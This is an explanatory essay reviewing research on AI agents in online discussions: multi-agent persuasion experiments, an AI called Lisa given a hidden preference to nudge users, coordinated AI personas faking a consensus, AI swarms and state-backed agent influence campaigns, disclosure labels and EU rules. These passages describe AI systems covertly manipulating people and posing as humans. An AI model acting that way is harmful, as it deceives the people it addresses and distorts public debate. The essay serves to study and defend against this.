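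On a forum, an AI participant also avoids the hidden assistant's problem of having to change the subject to make its case. Everyone who opens a thread about the cycle lane has come to read about it, so the AI can argue at length. The deltas on r/ChangeMyView suggest that AI replies can persuade people in such a setting, at least those who have asked for a challenge. If several accounts agree, social pressure may add to the effect of the arguments.

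The number of readers could matter more than any of this. A post that moves 200 readers by one point each causes about 15 times as much total change as a private conversation that moves one resident by 13 points, even though no single reader would notice it. Some of those readers may then repeat the argument in their own words to neighbours who know them. But the people who follow a political thread closely are often those with the firmest views. Velez and colleagues make this point about people who bring up politics with a chatbot, and it probably applies to the residents who post most about the lane. An AI may be most likely to move readers who came for practical information, such as when the roadworks start.

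## What changes when several machines join a group

A cycling group can make exactly the same case for the lane with five accounts as with one. If the five accounts shift residents' views further, the extra effect must come from how many speakers seem to hold the view or how they behave towards one another, rather than from the arguments.

### The same arguments from one, three or five agents

Song and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate the effect of the number of agents. They recruited adults online to discuss in a text chat whether to allow self-driving cars on public roads and whether violent video games make young people violent. Their paper gives the number of people in the analysis as both 93 and 94. About a third talked with one agent, a third with three and a third with five, and the researchers told everyone that the agents were AI. Agents in a group took turns presenting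 a prepared list of arguments, while a single agent presented the whole list in the same order. The agents argued for each person's side on one question and against it on the other.

People who talked with three agents that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points towards the agents' position on a scale from 1 to 6, while people who talked with one such agent moved 0.16 points away from its position. The difference of 0.67 points would be about 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is large for a change in the number of speakers alone. But with about 30 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.1 points. Three agents were clearly more persuasive than one on video games, but no more persuasive on cars.

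Five agents did not shift opinions further than three, and some people in the five-agent group moved away from the agents' position. Song and colleagues suggest that this was reactance, in which people who feel pushed hold their views more firmly to defend their freedom to disagree. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure reactance. When the agents took a person's own side, there was nothing to resist, and people's opinions became more extreme by 0.58 points with five agents, 0.13 with three and 0.25 with one. The one-agent result was not statistically different from either of the others, so opinions did not steadily harden as the number of agents grew.

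The experiment also gives early evidence that some people feel pressure from software that they know to be software. When the topic was video games, people rated how much they felt they had to agree at an average of 2.9 out of 7 with one agent and 3.7 with five. When the researchers asked directly about pressure, one person reported feeling it in the one-agent group, four in the three-agent group and six in the five-agent group. One of the six compared the agents to a high school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". However, people didn't rate the agents' opinions as any more informative when there were more agents, so they seem to have understood that repetition by machines adds no evidence.

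Two features of the study may have increased that pressure. A host agent ran each chat and sometimes pointed out that the other agents all agreed, which made two people feel like outsiders. The five-agent group was also about seven years younger on average than the one-agent group, and its younger members reported more pressure. Based on the study's estimate of the effect of age, this gap could account for about a third of the difference in pressure when the topic was self-driving cars. Town forums have no such host, but the likes under each post also show people how many others agree.

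### A description game with up to 18 agents

In September 2026, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, reported what happens as machines make up a larger share of a group. Each group had 24 players, some human and some AI, who played a game over 40 rounds:

1. The platform paired the players at random and showed everyone the same tangram, an abstract figure made of flat geometric pieces.
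2. Each player described the figure in one English sentence, without seeing what their partner was writing.
3. Each player then saw the partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. A higher score earned more money.
4. Everyone got a new partner and described the same figure again.

There was no single correct description, so the group had to settle on one. The human players, recruited from Chinese universities, knew that any partner might be an AI but not how many were. In the table, a final agreement of 1 would mean that everyone's last descriptions had the same meaning.

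| AI share | Humans and agents | Final agreement | Compared with humans alone | Who moved further towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 and 0 | 0.695 | – | – |
| 12.5% | 21 and 3 | 0.751 | 8.0% higher | Agents, but could be chance |
| 33.3% | 16 and 8 | 0.534 | 23.1% lower | Humans |
| 50% | 12 and 12 | 0.594 | 14.5% lower | Humans |
| 75% | 6 and 18 | 0.725 | 4.3% higher | Humans |

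A few agents seem to have helped people agree, because the agents adapted to human descriptions. When agents made up a third or a half of the group, neither side fully adapted to the other, and agreement fell. At three quarters, agreement recovered, but the group settled on the agents' kind of description. With three agents, typical words in the final descriptions included "rabbit" and "sit". With 18, they included "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical", and almost nobody compared the figure to anything in the real world. The six people in the group with 18 agents had largely adopted the shared description, but they said they agreed with it less than people in the three-agent group agreed with theirs.

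Chen and colleagues report that when agents made up a third of the group, their share of the final words was 60.7 percent, adjusted for group size. On this scale, 50 percent would mean that the average agent and the average human contributed equally, so 60.7 percent implies that the average agent contributed about one and a half times as much as the average human. Without the adjustment, the agents' share would be nearer 44 percent, which is still more than their third of the group.

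The agents gained this influence through repetition rather than argument. Before any player had seen a partner's sentence, the agents' descriptions were far more alike than the humans', because one model wrote them all. A player may get descriptions of a rabbit, a dancer and a boat from three humans, then nearly the same list of triangles from every agent. In the first 20 rounds, the humans also borrowed more from their partners than the agents did. Moving towards the description that comes up most often is a sensible way to score points. Each adjustment is small and harmless, but together they let the agents determine which words the group uses.

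The researchers tested this explanation by changing the agents in groups where they made up a third of the players. When they told the agents to stick to their own wording, agreement fell by a further 9.6 percent, but the agents' influence over the ideas in the final descriptions, relative to their influence over the words, more than doubled. When they told the agents to copy their partners, that relative influence fell by 43 percent and agreement did not clearly change. With a smaller model, which couldn't keep its descriptions steady from round to round, agreement rose back to 0.725. An operator who wants to control what a group settles on would therefore choose agents that stick to their own wording, at the risk that the group never agrees.

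The percentages are uncertain because Chen and colleagues ran only one group for each share of agents. The 24 players in a group keep influencing each other, so they are closer to one observation than to 24. The 8.0 percent rise could simply mean that one group happened to agree easily. The study also used a single figure and a single family of models, so the exact shares at which agreement fell and recovered could be different with other figures or models.

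Naming an abstract shape is also very different from changing a contested belief. The players had no stake in whether the figure was a rabbit, and the researchers paid them to match each other's labels. A shopkeeper who thinks the cycle lane will ruin her business has no such incentive to adopt her neighbours' opinion. The game is better evidence about how groups settle on shared vocabulary, such as whether a town calls the plan "the parking cut" or "the safety scheme". Several accounts running on one model would probably keep offering the same label.

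### How a voice that never moves can shift a group

A simple model shows how much a speaker can gain just by refusing to move. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the basic version in 1974. In each round, every member replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them. Suppose that all the residents start at 50 out of 100 on the cycle lane, and that an AI participant always argues for 80. Each resident gives the AI a weight of only 0.02 and divides the other 0.98 between themselves and their neighbours:

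new opinion = 0.98 × old opinion + 0.02 × the AI's position

After one round the residents have moved from 50 to 50.6, a change nobody would notice. The gap between them and the AI has shrunk from 30 points to 29.4, or 0.98 of its original size. It shrinks by the same factor every round, so after 50 rounds it is 0.98^50, or about 0.36, of its original size, and the residents are at about 69. With enough rounds, they would get arbitrarily close to 80.

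That result depends on people forgetting where they started. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen later added a weight for each person's original opinion, as in the earlier example of AI-edited posts. This weight might stand for their experience or their interests. If residents give their starting point a weight of 0.08 in every round, the formula becomes:

new opinion = 0.90 × old opinion + 0.02 × the AI's position + 0.08 × starting opinion

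Opinions now stop moving when the pull of the AI balances the pull of the starting point. The AI's pull is 0.02 of the combined 0.10, so the residents settle 20 percent of the way towards its position, at 56, and further posting does not move them. Their fairly weak attachment to their own experience prevents most of the AI's influence.

An operator can also gain influence in this model by running more accounts. If the cycling group runs five accounts and residents give each a weight of 0.02, the accounts have a combined weight of 0.10, compared with 0.08 for the starting point. The residents then settle at about 67, which is 56 percent of the way from the starting point to the accounts' position. But if they know that one operator runs all five and give them a combined weight of 0.02, they settle at 56 as before, about 11 points lower, because they count the operator as one source instead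 of five.

None of this is specific to machines. A resident who never changes her mind has the same effect. If she argues for 20 and a single AI argues for 80 with the same weight, the group in the first version stays at 50. But unlike the AI, she gets tired, and she can't open four more accounts as easily as an operator can.

The model treats an opinion as a number without reasons, so a new traffic survey can't change anything. It also keeps the weights fixed, although people stop listening to a speaker who repeats the same point. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, some of the people facing five agents moved in the opposite direction. The model assumes that everyone hears everyone else in every round, but most residents open a thread only once. The weights of 0.02 and 0.08 are invented, and nobody has measured such weights for AI participants in a forum. The model can therefore show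 how a small, steady influence might add up, but it can't predict how far opinion in a real town would move.

### Where the AI sits in a discussion

The weight that people give an AI may also depend on how the software presents it. Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, put 18 pairs of people who already knew each other on video calls with a talking AI called Lisa. The pairs played consultants advising a school on questions such as which rooms to prioritise on a campus on Mars. They did not know that the researchers had given Lisa a preference of its own on each question and told it to nudge them towards it. Each pair tried three layouts:

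- Lisa appeared at the table with them and could speak when the conversation paused.
- Lisa waited at the edge of the screen until someone invited it to the table.
- Lisa was absent from the shared room, but each person could consult it alone in a private one.

When Lisa was at the table, the pairs challenged it together and warned each other when it was taking sides. But they also politely let it finish and asked for its opinion when the conversation slowed, which gave it more chances to push its preference. In the second layout, most pairs invited it over early, often out of curiosity about its raised hand, and then left it there for the rest of the call. One person said sending it away "didn't really feel worth it". If a forum lets members mute an AI, few of them might use the option.

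Lisa's influence was hardest to notice in the private rooms. People went in with a specific question and usually accepted an answer that seemed to support their own idea. One participant asked about cooking as a way to bring students together. Lisa praised the idea and suggested that the students trace where each ingredient came from, which suited its instruction to promote a view of humanity as one connected system. Another pair had agreed on cultural activities before consulting Lisa, and both came back talking about trade.

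People rated Lisa's influence on their decisions about the same in all three layouts. The actual influence may still have differed, because people can't rate influence they didn't notice, and the researchers did not measure how far each layout changed people's beliefs. The invented problems also gave people little reason to resist. The study is more useful for showing how influence can escape notice than for estimating its size.

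In the private rooms, each person also talked to a separate copy of Lisa. Neither copy had access to the other's conversation, but both had the same hidden preference. When the two people returned to the shared room with ideas about trade, each could have taken the other's agreement as a sign that an idea was good, even though both had been talking to the same system.

### Why ten copies are not ten witnesses

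Suppose a resident thinks the lane is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that any witness gets such questions right 60 percent of the time. A witness is then 1.5 times as likely to say "safe" if the lane is safe as if it isn't (0.6 divided by 0.4), so each independent witness who says "safe" should multiply the resident's odds that it is safe by 1.5. After ten such witnesses, the odds are about 58 to 1, and she can be 98 percent confident that the lane is safe.

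If the ten are copies of one model that always give the same answer, only the first answer counts as evidence, and she should be 60 percent confident. If the cycling group has instructed all ten to say the lane is safe, they would say it whether or not it was true. Their agreement is then no evidence, and she should stay at 50 percent, even though all three cases can look identical on the screen.

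Real copies don't match perfectly, because language models choose their words partly at random. Statisticians have a formula for the partial overlap. If the errors of *n* sources have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then averaging their estimates is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If ten accounts each estimate how much trade the shops would lose, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, their estimates together are about as informative as 1.2 independent ones. A hundred such estimates would still be equivalent to fewer than 1.3, so accounts beyond the first few add almost no information, though they make the view look more widely supported.

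Human neighbours aren't fully independent either, since many read the same local paper. But they have walked down the high street at different times and want different things from it, so their errors are less likely to match. Operators can easily imitate this variety by having one account pose as a cyclist, another as a bus driver and a third as a shopkeeper, each with its own way of writing. The researchers behind the bot-detection tool Botometer warn in Stuff (2026) that a network of AI accounts could make it look as if people in both parties oppose a candidate. Agreement among people with little in common is usually better evidence than agreement among friends. Varied personas make the copies look more independent, so their agreement seems like better evidence even though their judgements are just as closely linked.

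### True messages and a false impression

The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* describes the main danger of synthetic consensus as the illusion that "everyone is saying this", which can change beliefs and norms even when people dispute individual claims.

Suppose 40 percent of the town supports the lane, and 20 residents have posted in the thread in the same proportion, 8 in favour and 12 against. The cycling group then adds ten accounts, each posting a different accurate fact in favour of the lane. Now 18 of the 30 posts support the lane, and a newcomer would reasonably guess that 60 percent of the town does too.

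A fact-checker would find nothing to correct in any of the ten new posts. The newcomer is wrong about what the town thinks, which no post mentions. The mistake comes from assuming, as readers do in any thread, that separate accounts belong to separate people who decided for themselves to post. If the accounts don't invent biographies, only their number and their separate names are misleading.

This is a problem for the view that honest reasons are enough. Someone who judges each post separately by that standard will approve all ten. To object, they have to consider what the ten posts, as a single act by the cycling group, lead readers to believe. A reader can do that only if the group discloses that the accounts are acting together.

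A synthetic consensus could also become a real one. Opponents who think they have lost may stop posting, while quiet supporters speak up and repeat the new arguments in their own words. If that happens, deleting the ten accounts a month later will not restore the original discussion. The remaining posts will come from real people who hold those opinions, although some formed them from a false picture of what their neighbours believed.

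### AI swarms observed, simulated and forecast

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in the journal Science by 22 researchers, consider this danger on a much larger scale. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

- keep lasting identities and memories
- work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content
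- adapt as people and platforms respond to them
- need very little human oversight
- can operate on several platforms.

Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same messages on a fixed schedule. This helps investigators catch them, because many strangers are unlikely to post the same sentence at the same time. A swarm of AI accounts could word the same point differently in each post, which would make it harder to detect this way.

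In 2023, Yang and Menczer of the Observatory on Social Media found over a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts and replied to and retweeted one another, partly to promote suspicious cryptocurrency sites. Their paper, *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, reports that software for detecting AI-written text could not tell these accounts from human ones, but that they could be detected by their patterns of coordination. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, found growing amounts of both AI-written content and coordinated activity in posts about the 2024 US presidential election.

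A more recent case nearly fits the definition of a swarm. In September 2026 The New York Times reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had released hundreds of AI agents. The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok by themselves and filled them with false posts about politics. US officials called it one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had run every stage of an influence campaign. In other recent cases people did more of the work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users, probably in China, who repeatedly asked ChatGPT for social media posts as part of a covert campaign against US data centres.

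There is much less evidence that any of this changed opinions. The Times article, which ChinaTechNews reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), calls the agents' campaigns crude. According to the Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), agents run by IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, posted both for and against Israel's prime minister before an election. IntelEye's co-founder said that only about 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts it bought worked and that the agents' comments were not very successful at boosting engagement. He also said the project was defensive research, which gives him a reason to play down its effect. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) concludes that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but that their effect on public opinion remains in question.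 Schroeder and colleagues themselves note that in Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

Simulations produce larger effects, but the people being influenced are simulated too. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes a simulated version of X in which ten AI agents promoted an invented candidate to 40 agents playing ordinary users. The ten coordinated without human direction, and the researchers found consistent results with 500 agents.

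In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave 200 language-model stand-ins the opinions of real Reddit users and added 80 agents that argued against the majority. After 50 rounds, 35 percent of the stand-ins opposed capitalism, compared with 2 percent without the agents, and 0.5 percent opposed feminism, compared with zero. On abortion, 20 agents had no detectable effect, but 40 or more did. When the researchers removed the 80 agents after ten rounds, almost all of the shift disappeared, but when they waited until round 30, the shift lasted to the end.

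That last result is the closest thing to evidence that a synthetic consensus can become self-sustaining, but it is weak evidence about people because the stand-ins were language models too. Chen and colleagues found that agents running on one model start out alike, so a population of them may lack the variety that helps a real town resist influence. The simulation was also sensitive to its settings. Twenty agents among 200 had no effect, but a single agent whose posts reached all of 50 stand-ins raised opposition to abortion from 10 to 43 percent. The number of agents may therefore matter less than how many people see their posts.

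The rest is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues say swarms could map a community's networks, test millions of small variations in their messages and stay for years, gradually changing how members talk. Swarms could also harass critics until they withdraw from public life, or spread so much doubt about election officials that people accept a postponed vote. The researchers call these claims conditional and mention trends that could limit the harm, such as people moving to smaller communities and relying more on accountable news outlets.

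Their forecast assumes that people will mistake coordinated machines for independent humans and change their beliefs as a result. Neither Song nor Chen tested this assumption. People in both experiments knew that they were, or might be, dealing with AI. Undisclosed AI accounts could have a stronger effect, because people would have no reason to discount them. Researchers could test the assumption in a private forum of forewarned volunteers. Half would read ten arguments about a plan from one account, and the other half would read the same ten from ten accounts. Everyone would then say what they thought of the plan and how many other members they believed supported it.

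Exposing a swarm can cause harm too. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome discovery, because people who learn that many accounts are fake may stop trusting the real ones. Members may also accuse each other of being bots. If the forum deletes ten fake accounts, a new resident who posts a fluent defence of the lane the following week will have trouble convincing other members that she is a real person.

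The shopkeepers could answer the cycling group's ten accounts with ten of their own. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning swarms can win such a contest, because outrage spreads better than calm argument and honest operators can't use deception. Even if the shopkeepers matched the cycling group with ten posts against the lane, only half of the 40 posts would come from residents. Support would be 18 posts, or 45 percent, which is close to the true figure of 40 percent, but anyone who wanted to know what the neighbours thought would have to work out which posts were theirs.

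## Whether knowing it is a machine protects people

Labeling a speaker as an AI is enough to protect people only if they then make suitable allowances for what it says. Researchers have tested this by giving people the same words with and without a label and measuring how far their opinions move. The label made little or no difference in most of these experiments, but in one of them, telling people what the AI was trying to do made a large difference.

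### The same message under different labels

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and the labels had no clear effect on this increase. Compared with no label, the AI label could plausibly have raised or lowered the increase by about two points. Of the readers who saw the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it. But the word "expert" may have made the AI sound more trustworthy than a plain label would.

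Earlier research was less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. Some of the disagreement may come from what researchers measured, because an argument can change someone's mind even if they rate it poorly.

Conversations have produced similar results to messages. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study in which talking to a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories whether they thought it was a machine or a person.

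### Disclosing the aim as well as the machine

The newest of these experiments, from July 2026, also tested fuller disclosure. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults each talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. They presented the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. It worked the same way for everyone, and only the disclosure varied.

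| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's side (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A card before the chat and a banner during it, both saying that AI generated the content | 13.1 |
| The same, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The plain label failed because it gave people no new information. Afterwards, 98 to 99 percent of each group said they had talked to an AI chatbot, including the group that saw no label. Nearly 30 percent of that group falsely remembered seeing one. The result therefore applies to people who already know they are talking to a machine. It doesn't show how residents who believed that Helen, the invented nurse, was real would react to an AI label on her posts.

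The fuller disclosure told people which side the chatbot would take, how it would argue and that it had been told to hide its goal. People who saw it found the conversation more manipulative and reported arguing back more. They also considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported heavier penalties for it, though they were no angrier. Everyone already knew that a campaign was behind the chat, so the details about its aim and method seem to have mattered. But the researchers disclosed everything together, and the instruction to hide the goal may have caused much of the reaction. A cycling group that openly told its AI to argue for the lane might lose less support.

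In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people moved by 6.3 points even after reading the instructions. That is close to the 6.9 points professional canvassers achieved in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, but the comparison is rough because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies on which people had proved fairly easy to persuade. They also required everyone to exchange at least two rounds of messages, whereas outside an experiment some people would read the disclosure and leave.

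But more detailed warnings do not always help. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever they had done as justified. A banner saying "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. Warnings that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong lowered trust in it by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but people stayed about as convinced that they were right and were no more willing to make amends. The researchers fear that such warnings offer "a false sense of protection".

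The contrast between trust and influence is less certain than the paper's title suggests. People's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations under the stronger warnings. This could be chance, but the data are also consistent with a fall of about 0.2, which would match the fall in trust. Still, the warnings came nowhere near halving the chatbot's influence, whereas the disclosure in the British experiment did halve it. One likely reason is that the warnings said only what the chatbot "may" do, so people could assume that it flattered others but agreed with their own view on the merits. The British card stated what its chatbot was about to attempt. People may also resist a campaign more readily than being told they did nothing wrong.

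### Why people argue less with a machine

Telling people that they are talking to an AI could even make it more persuasive. In Tomaino's experiments on questions such as when to exercise, people who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were persuaded more than people who thought they were talking to a human. They used fewer words such as "but" and "however" and gave fewer reasons for their own view. Pilot studies suggest that this is because people think an AI is harder to persuade than a person. Many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance.

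Arguing back protects people because it makes them think of reasons for what they already believe. When Tomaino told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it, they argued more and its advantage over a supposed human shrank. The AI also lost this advantage when it sent a single message that nobody could answer, which fits the result from Gallegos and colleagues, whose readers couldn't reply either. The British experiment also fits this explanation, since the disclosure that halved persuasion made people argue back more. But people reported their arguing only after giving their final opinion, so it may not have caused the drop in persuasion.

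The study of conspiracy theories found no such difference between people who thought they were dealing with a machine and people who thought they were dealing with a person. People may defend a conspiracy theory against either, while few care enough about the best time of day to exercise to argue about it with a machine. If so, labelling a system as AI is most likely to make people less resistant on questions where they have only a mild preference, as many residents do about the cycle lane.

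Forum moderators could add a line to the label reminding residents that neighbours reading the thread might be persuaded, even if the AI never changes its position. This would give residents a reason to argue with the AI that they wouldn't have in a private chat, where nobody else is reading. Encouraging them by saying that an AI with fixed instructions was open to persuasion would be misleading.

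### Labels in group discussions

Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested labels in live group chats. Groups of four or five people in the UK spent ten minutes discussing whether health care should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, a program called ArgumentBot compared the conversation with a list of arguments compiled from a survey of 66 experts. It picked a missing argument at random and posted it with the words "Have you considered". It took no side and didn't ask anyone to reply.

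The first study had 1,786 participants and called the bot either "Alex" or "Alex (Moderator)". Not counting the bot's posts, groups made an average of 16.2 distinct arguments under both names, compared with 14.7 in groups without the bot. The second study, with 2,611 participants, added two names that revealed the bot was an AI. The last column of the table shows the change in how representative people felt the discussion was, compared with groups that had no bot.

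| Name shown in the second study | Distinct arguments per group | Change in rating (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 15.4 | – |
| Alex | 16.2 | −0.07, could be chance |
| Alex (AI Participant) | 16.4 | −0.15 |
| Alex (Moderator) | 17.4 | −0.19 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | 16.6 | −0.19 |

Groups with a moderator bot made 8 to 13 percent more distinct arguments than groups without one, and labelling the bot as an AI made no statistically significant difference. The bot's role seems to have mattered more. When the bot had no AI label, "Alex (Moderator)" had a clearly larger effect than plain "Alex", perhaps because people take more notice of someone in charge. Presenting an AI as a moderator may therefore increase its influence, even if people are told it is an AI.

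People in groups with the bot generally felt the discussion represented different views less well. In the second study they also felt members had less equal opportunity to contribute, although the balance of comments between members did not change. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot's points didn't always fit the conversation, and that its list of expert arguments left out fringe opinions. Ratings fell about as much whether or not the moderator bot had an AI label, so people probably disliked the interruptions more than the fact that a machine made them.

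The experiments measured which arguments people voiced, not what they came to believe. Some participants may also have guessed that plain "Alex" was a bot, since it began every message in the same way. But the main limitation is that ArgumentBot did not argue for a side, so the label gave people little reason to be wary. A label seems to make an AI like the one in version (c), which adds missing arguments from all sides, only slightly less effective. The result is weak evidence about whether a label protects residents from an AI that argues for one side.

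People's caution towards machines may also weaken as machines make up more of the group. After the description game run by Chen and colleagues, players looked back at nine exchanges, guessed whether each partner was a person or an AI, and rated how willing they were to adopt the partner's wording. In groups where agents made up half of the players or fewer, people were less willing when they thought the partner was an AI. Where agents made up three quarters, this reluctance disappeared and even reversed. But only six people were in that group, and some players may have guessed that a partner was an AI because they disliked the description.

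### How well people spot an undisclosed AI

People can recognise an AI without a label when it appears in a chatbot window and answers at length in polished prose, as in the British experiment. They do much worse with a single piece of text. When Gallegos and colleagues gave readers an AI-written message without a label, 39 percent thought a person had written it, 31 percent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

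A conversation offers more clues, but an operator can remove many of them. In a 2025 version of the Turing test, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and an AI, then say which was the person. Judges identified OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73 percent of the time when it had instructions to play a particular kind of human, and far less often without that persona. The judges knew that one was a machine and could ask it anything, whereas residents who read Helen's story have had no warning, and most will never ask her a question.

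People's confidence that they can recognize a bot barely predicts whether they can. For the Indiana University study *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked 964 people to judge 20 Twitter profiles, half of them bots. Confidence beforehand explained only about 1 percent of the variation in accuracy. Confidence afterward was unrelated to accuracy, and people who had become more confident had done slightly worse. The study predates most AI accounts that can hold a conversation, which are probably harder to spot.

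### The cost of suspicion

People can also overestimate how many accounts are bots. Before judging the profiles, participants in the Indiana study estimated that 31.9 percent of social media accounts were bots, and afterwards they estimated 37.8 percent. Yan and colleagues compare these figures with Twitter's own estimate of 5 percent, a 2017 academic estimate of 9 to 15 percent, and Elon Musk's claim of 20 percent. Nobody knows the true figure, which may have risen since, so the size of the error is uncertain. The increase in participants' estimates is also hard to interpret because the study had no control group and half the profiles they had just judged were bots.

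In October 2026 the Ukrainian news site Texty returned to this research in *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none"). The article describes how people dismiss political opponents as bots instead of considering their arguments. Yan and colleagues took this claim from two earlier studies and did not test it themselves. Texty also quotes the researcher Renée DiResta on a popular story that Ukrainian strikes on data centres had silenced Russian bots. She thinks the story appealed to people partly because it supported a comforting belief that their political opponents aren't real.

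Overestimating the number of bots leads even people who are fairly good at spotting them to make false accusations. Suppose a town forum has 200 accounts, of which ten are AI. A resident suspects seven of the ten, but also 38 of the 190 real people, so only 16 percent of her 45 suspects are machines. If she believed that 32 percent of accounts were AI, she would expect about 62 percent of her suspects to be machines and would feel far more justified in ignoring or accusing them.

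Reliable labels would reduce this harm because residents would have less reason to suspect unlabeled accounts. But, as with a ban, the same trust would help an operator who broke the rule, since an unlabeled Helen would look more human.

### Reducing influence and respecting the listener

Some people want an AI to disclose that it is a machine because they hope disclosure will make it less persuasive. Others think operators owe people disclosure out of respect, since people are entitled to know what is addressing them. Experiments that measure persuasion test only whether disclosure makes an AI less persuasive.

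People may want to know that a speaker is an AI even if its arguments persuade them just as much as before. A resident who knows that an AI is taking part in a discussion about parking can then decide whether to spend an evening replying to it and how much to reveal about her own life. Similarly, a doctor should tell a patient about the risks of an operation even if nearly every patient goes ahead anyway.

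Keeping the same opinion after learning that a message came from an AI can also be sensible, for instance when the AI links to a genuine survey. For the same reason, disclosure that halves an AI's influence isn't obviously a success. The British experiment measured the overall change in opinion, so we can't tell from it whether people discounted weak claims more than strong ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments may want to use chatbots to inform the public, and a health authority that disclosed its aim might make its accurate advice less persuasive.

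A better test would vary the kind of argument as well as the label. Some readers would see a traffic survey they could check, and others a first-person story about an accident, each with or without an AI label. If people weigh the label properly, it should greatly weaken the story, because a machine can't have had the accident, but hardly affect the survey. Gallegos and colleagues also expect a label to reduce an AI's persuasiveness more when its messages sound human, since their own messages relied on evidence and expert opinion.

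The existing results already make it harder to defend not telling people that they are talking to an AI or what it aims to do. An operator loses little by labeling its AI if the label doesn't make it less persuasive. And if people are much less persuaded once they know the AI's aim, the operator was benefiting from their ignorance of something they considered relevant.

A label shows respect for the listener, but it is not an adequate safeguard. The clearly labelled chatbot in the British experiment still moved people by about 13 points, and telling residents that a machine had posted a false traffic count would not excuse the falsehood. Fuller disclosure offers more protection, but people may stop noticing it after repeated exposure, and it depends on the operator to write it truthfully. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and that outsiders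 should be able to audit them. Even with an honest disclosure, residents still have to work out which of the AI's claims are true.

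## What laws, platforms and AI developers now require

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required some AI systems to disclose that they are AI. They do not have to disclose what they are trying to do, which was also part of the disclosure that halved a chatbot's influence in the British experiment. Article 5 separately bans manipulation and covers a system's aims and methods, but it applies only to serious harm. US law, platforms and AI developers each cover some of what these two articles leave out.

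### Who has to tell people in the EU

The AI Act places duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The European Commission's *Article 50*, the official online text of the provision, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".

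The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret these words. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, but they are the best indication of how regulators will apply it. The Commission considers AI bots on social networks covered. It allows the exception for obvious AI only where almost no doubt remains, and rules it out where the public can reach the system and children or elderly people may not recognise it, as on a town forum. The notice must come no later than the first interaction, and a line in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant" is not enough. The system must also identify itself if someone asks what it is or seems confused about it.

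The Commission wants AI agents to disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting, which goes further than the text of Article 50. The labelled account in version (b) of the cycle-lane thread would therefore have to name the cycling group, but would not have to say that the group had told it to argue for the lane. A court might decide that Article 50 does not require the account to name the group.

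If the cycling group rents a ready-made posting agent, the company that sells it has to build in the notice. If the group assembles its own bot from a language model, the group becomes the provider and has to build in the notice itself. But the definition of a provider refers to systems that someone puts into use "under their own name or trademark", and the group's lawyer would probably argue that a secret account called Helen doesn't fit that description well.

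### AI text about public matters

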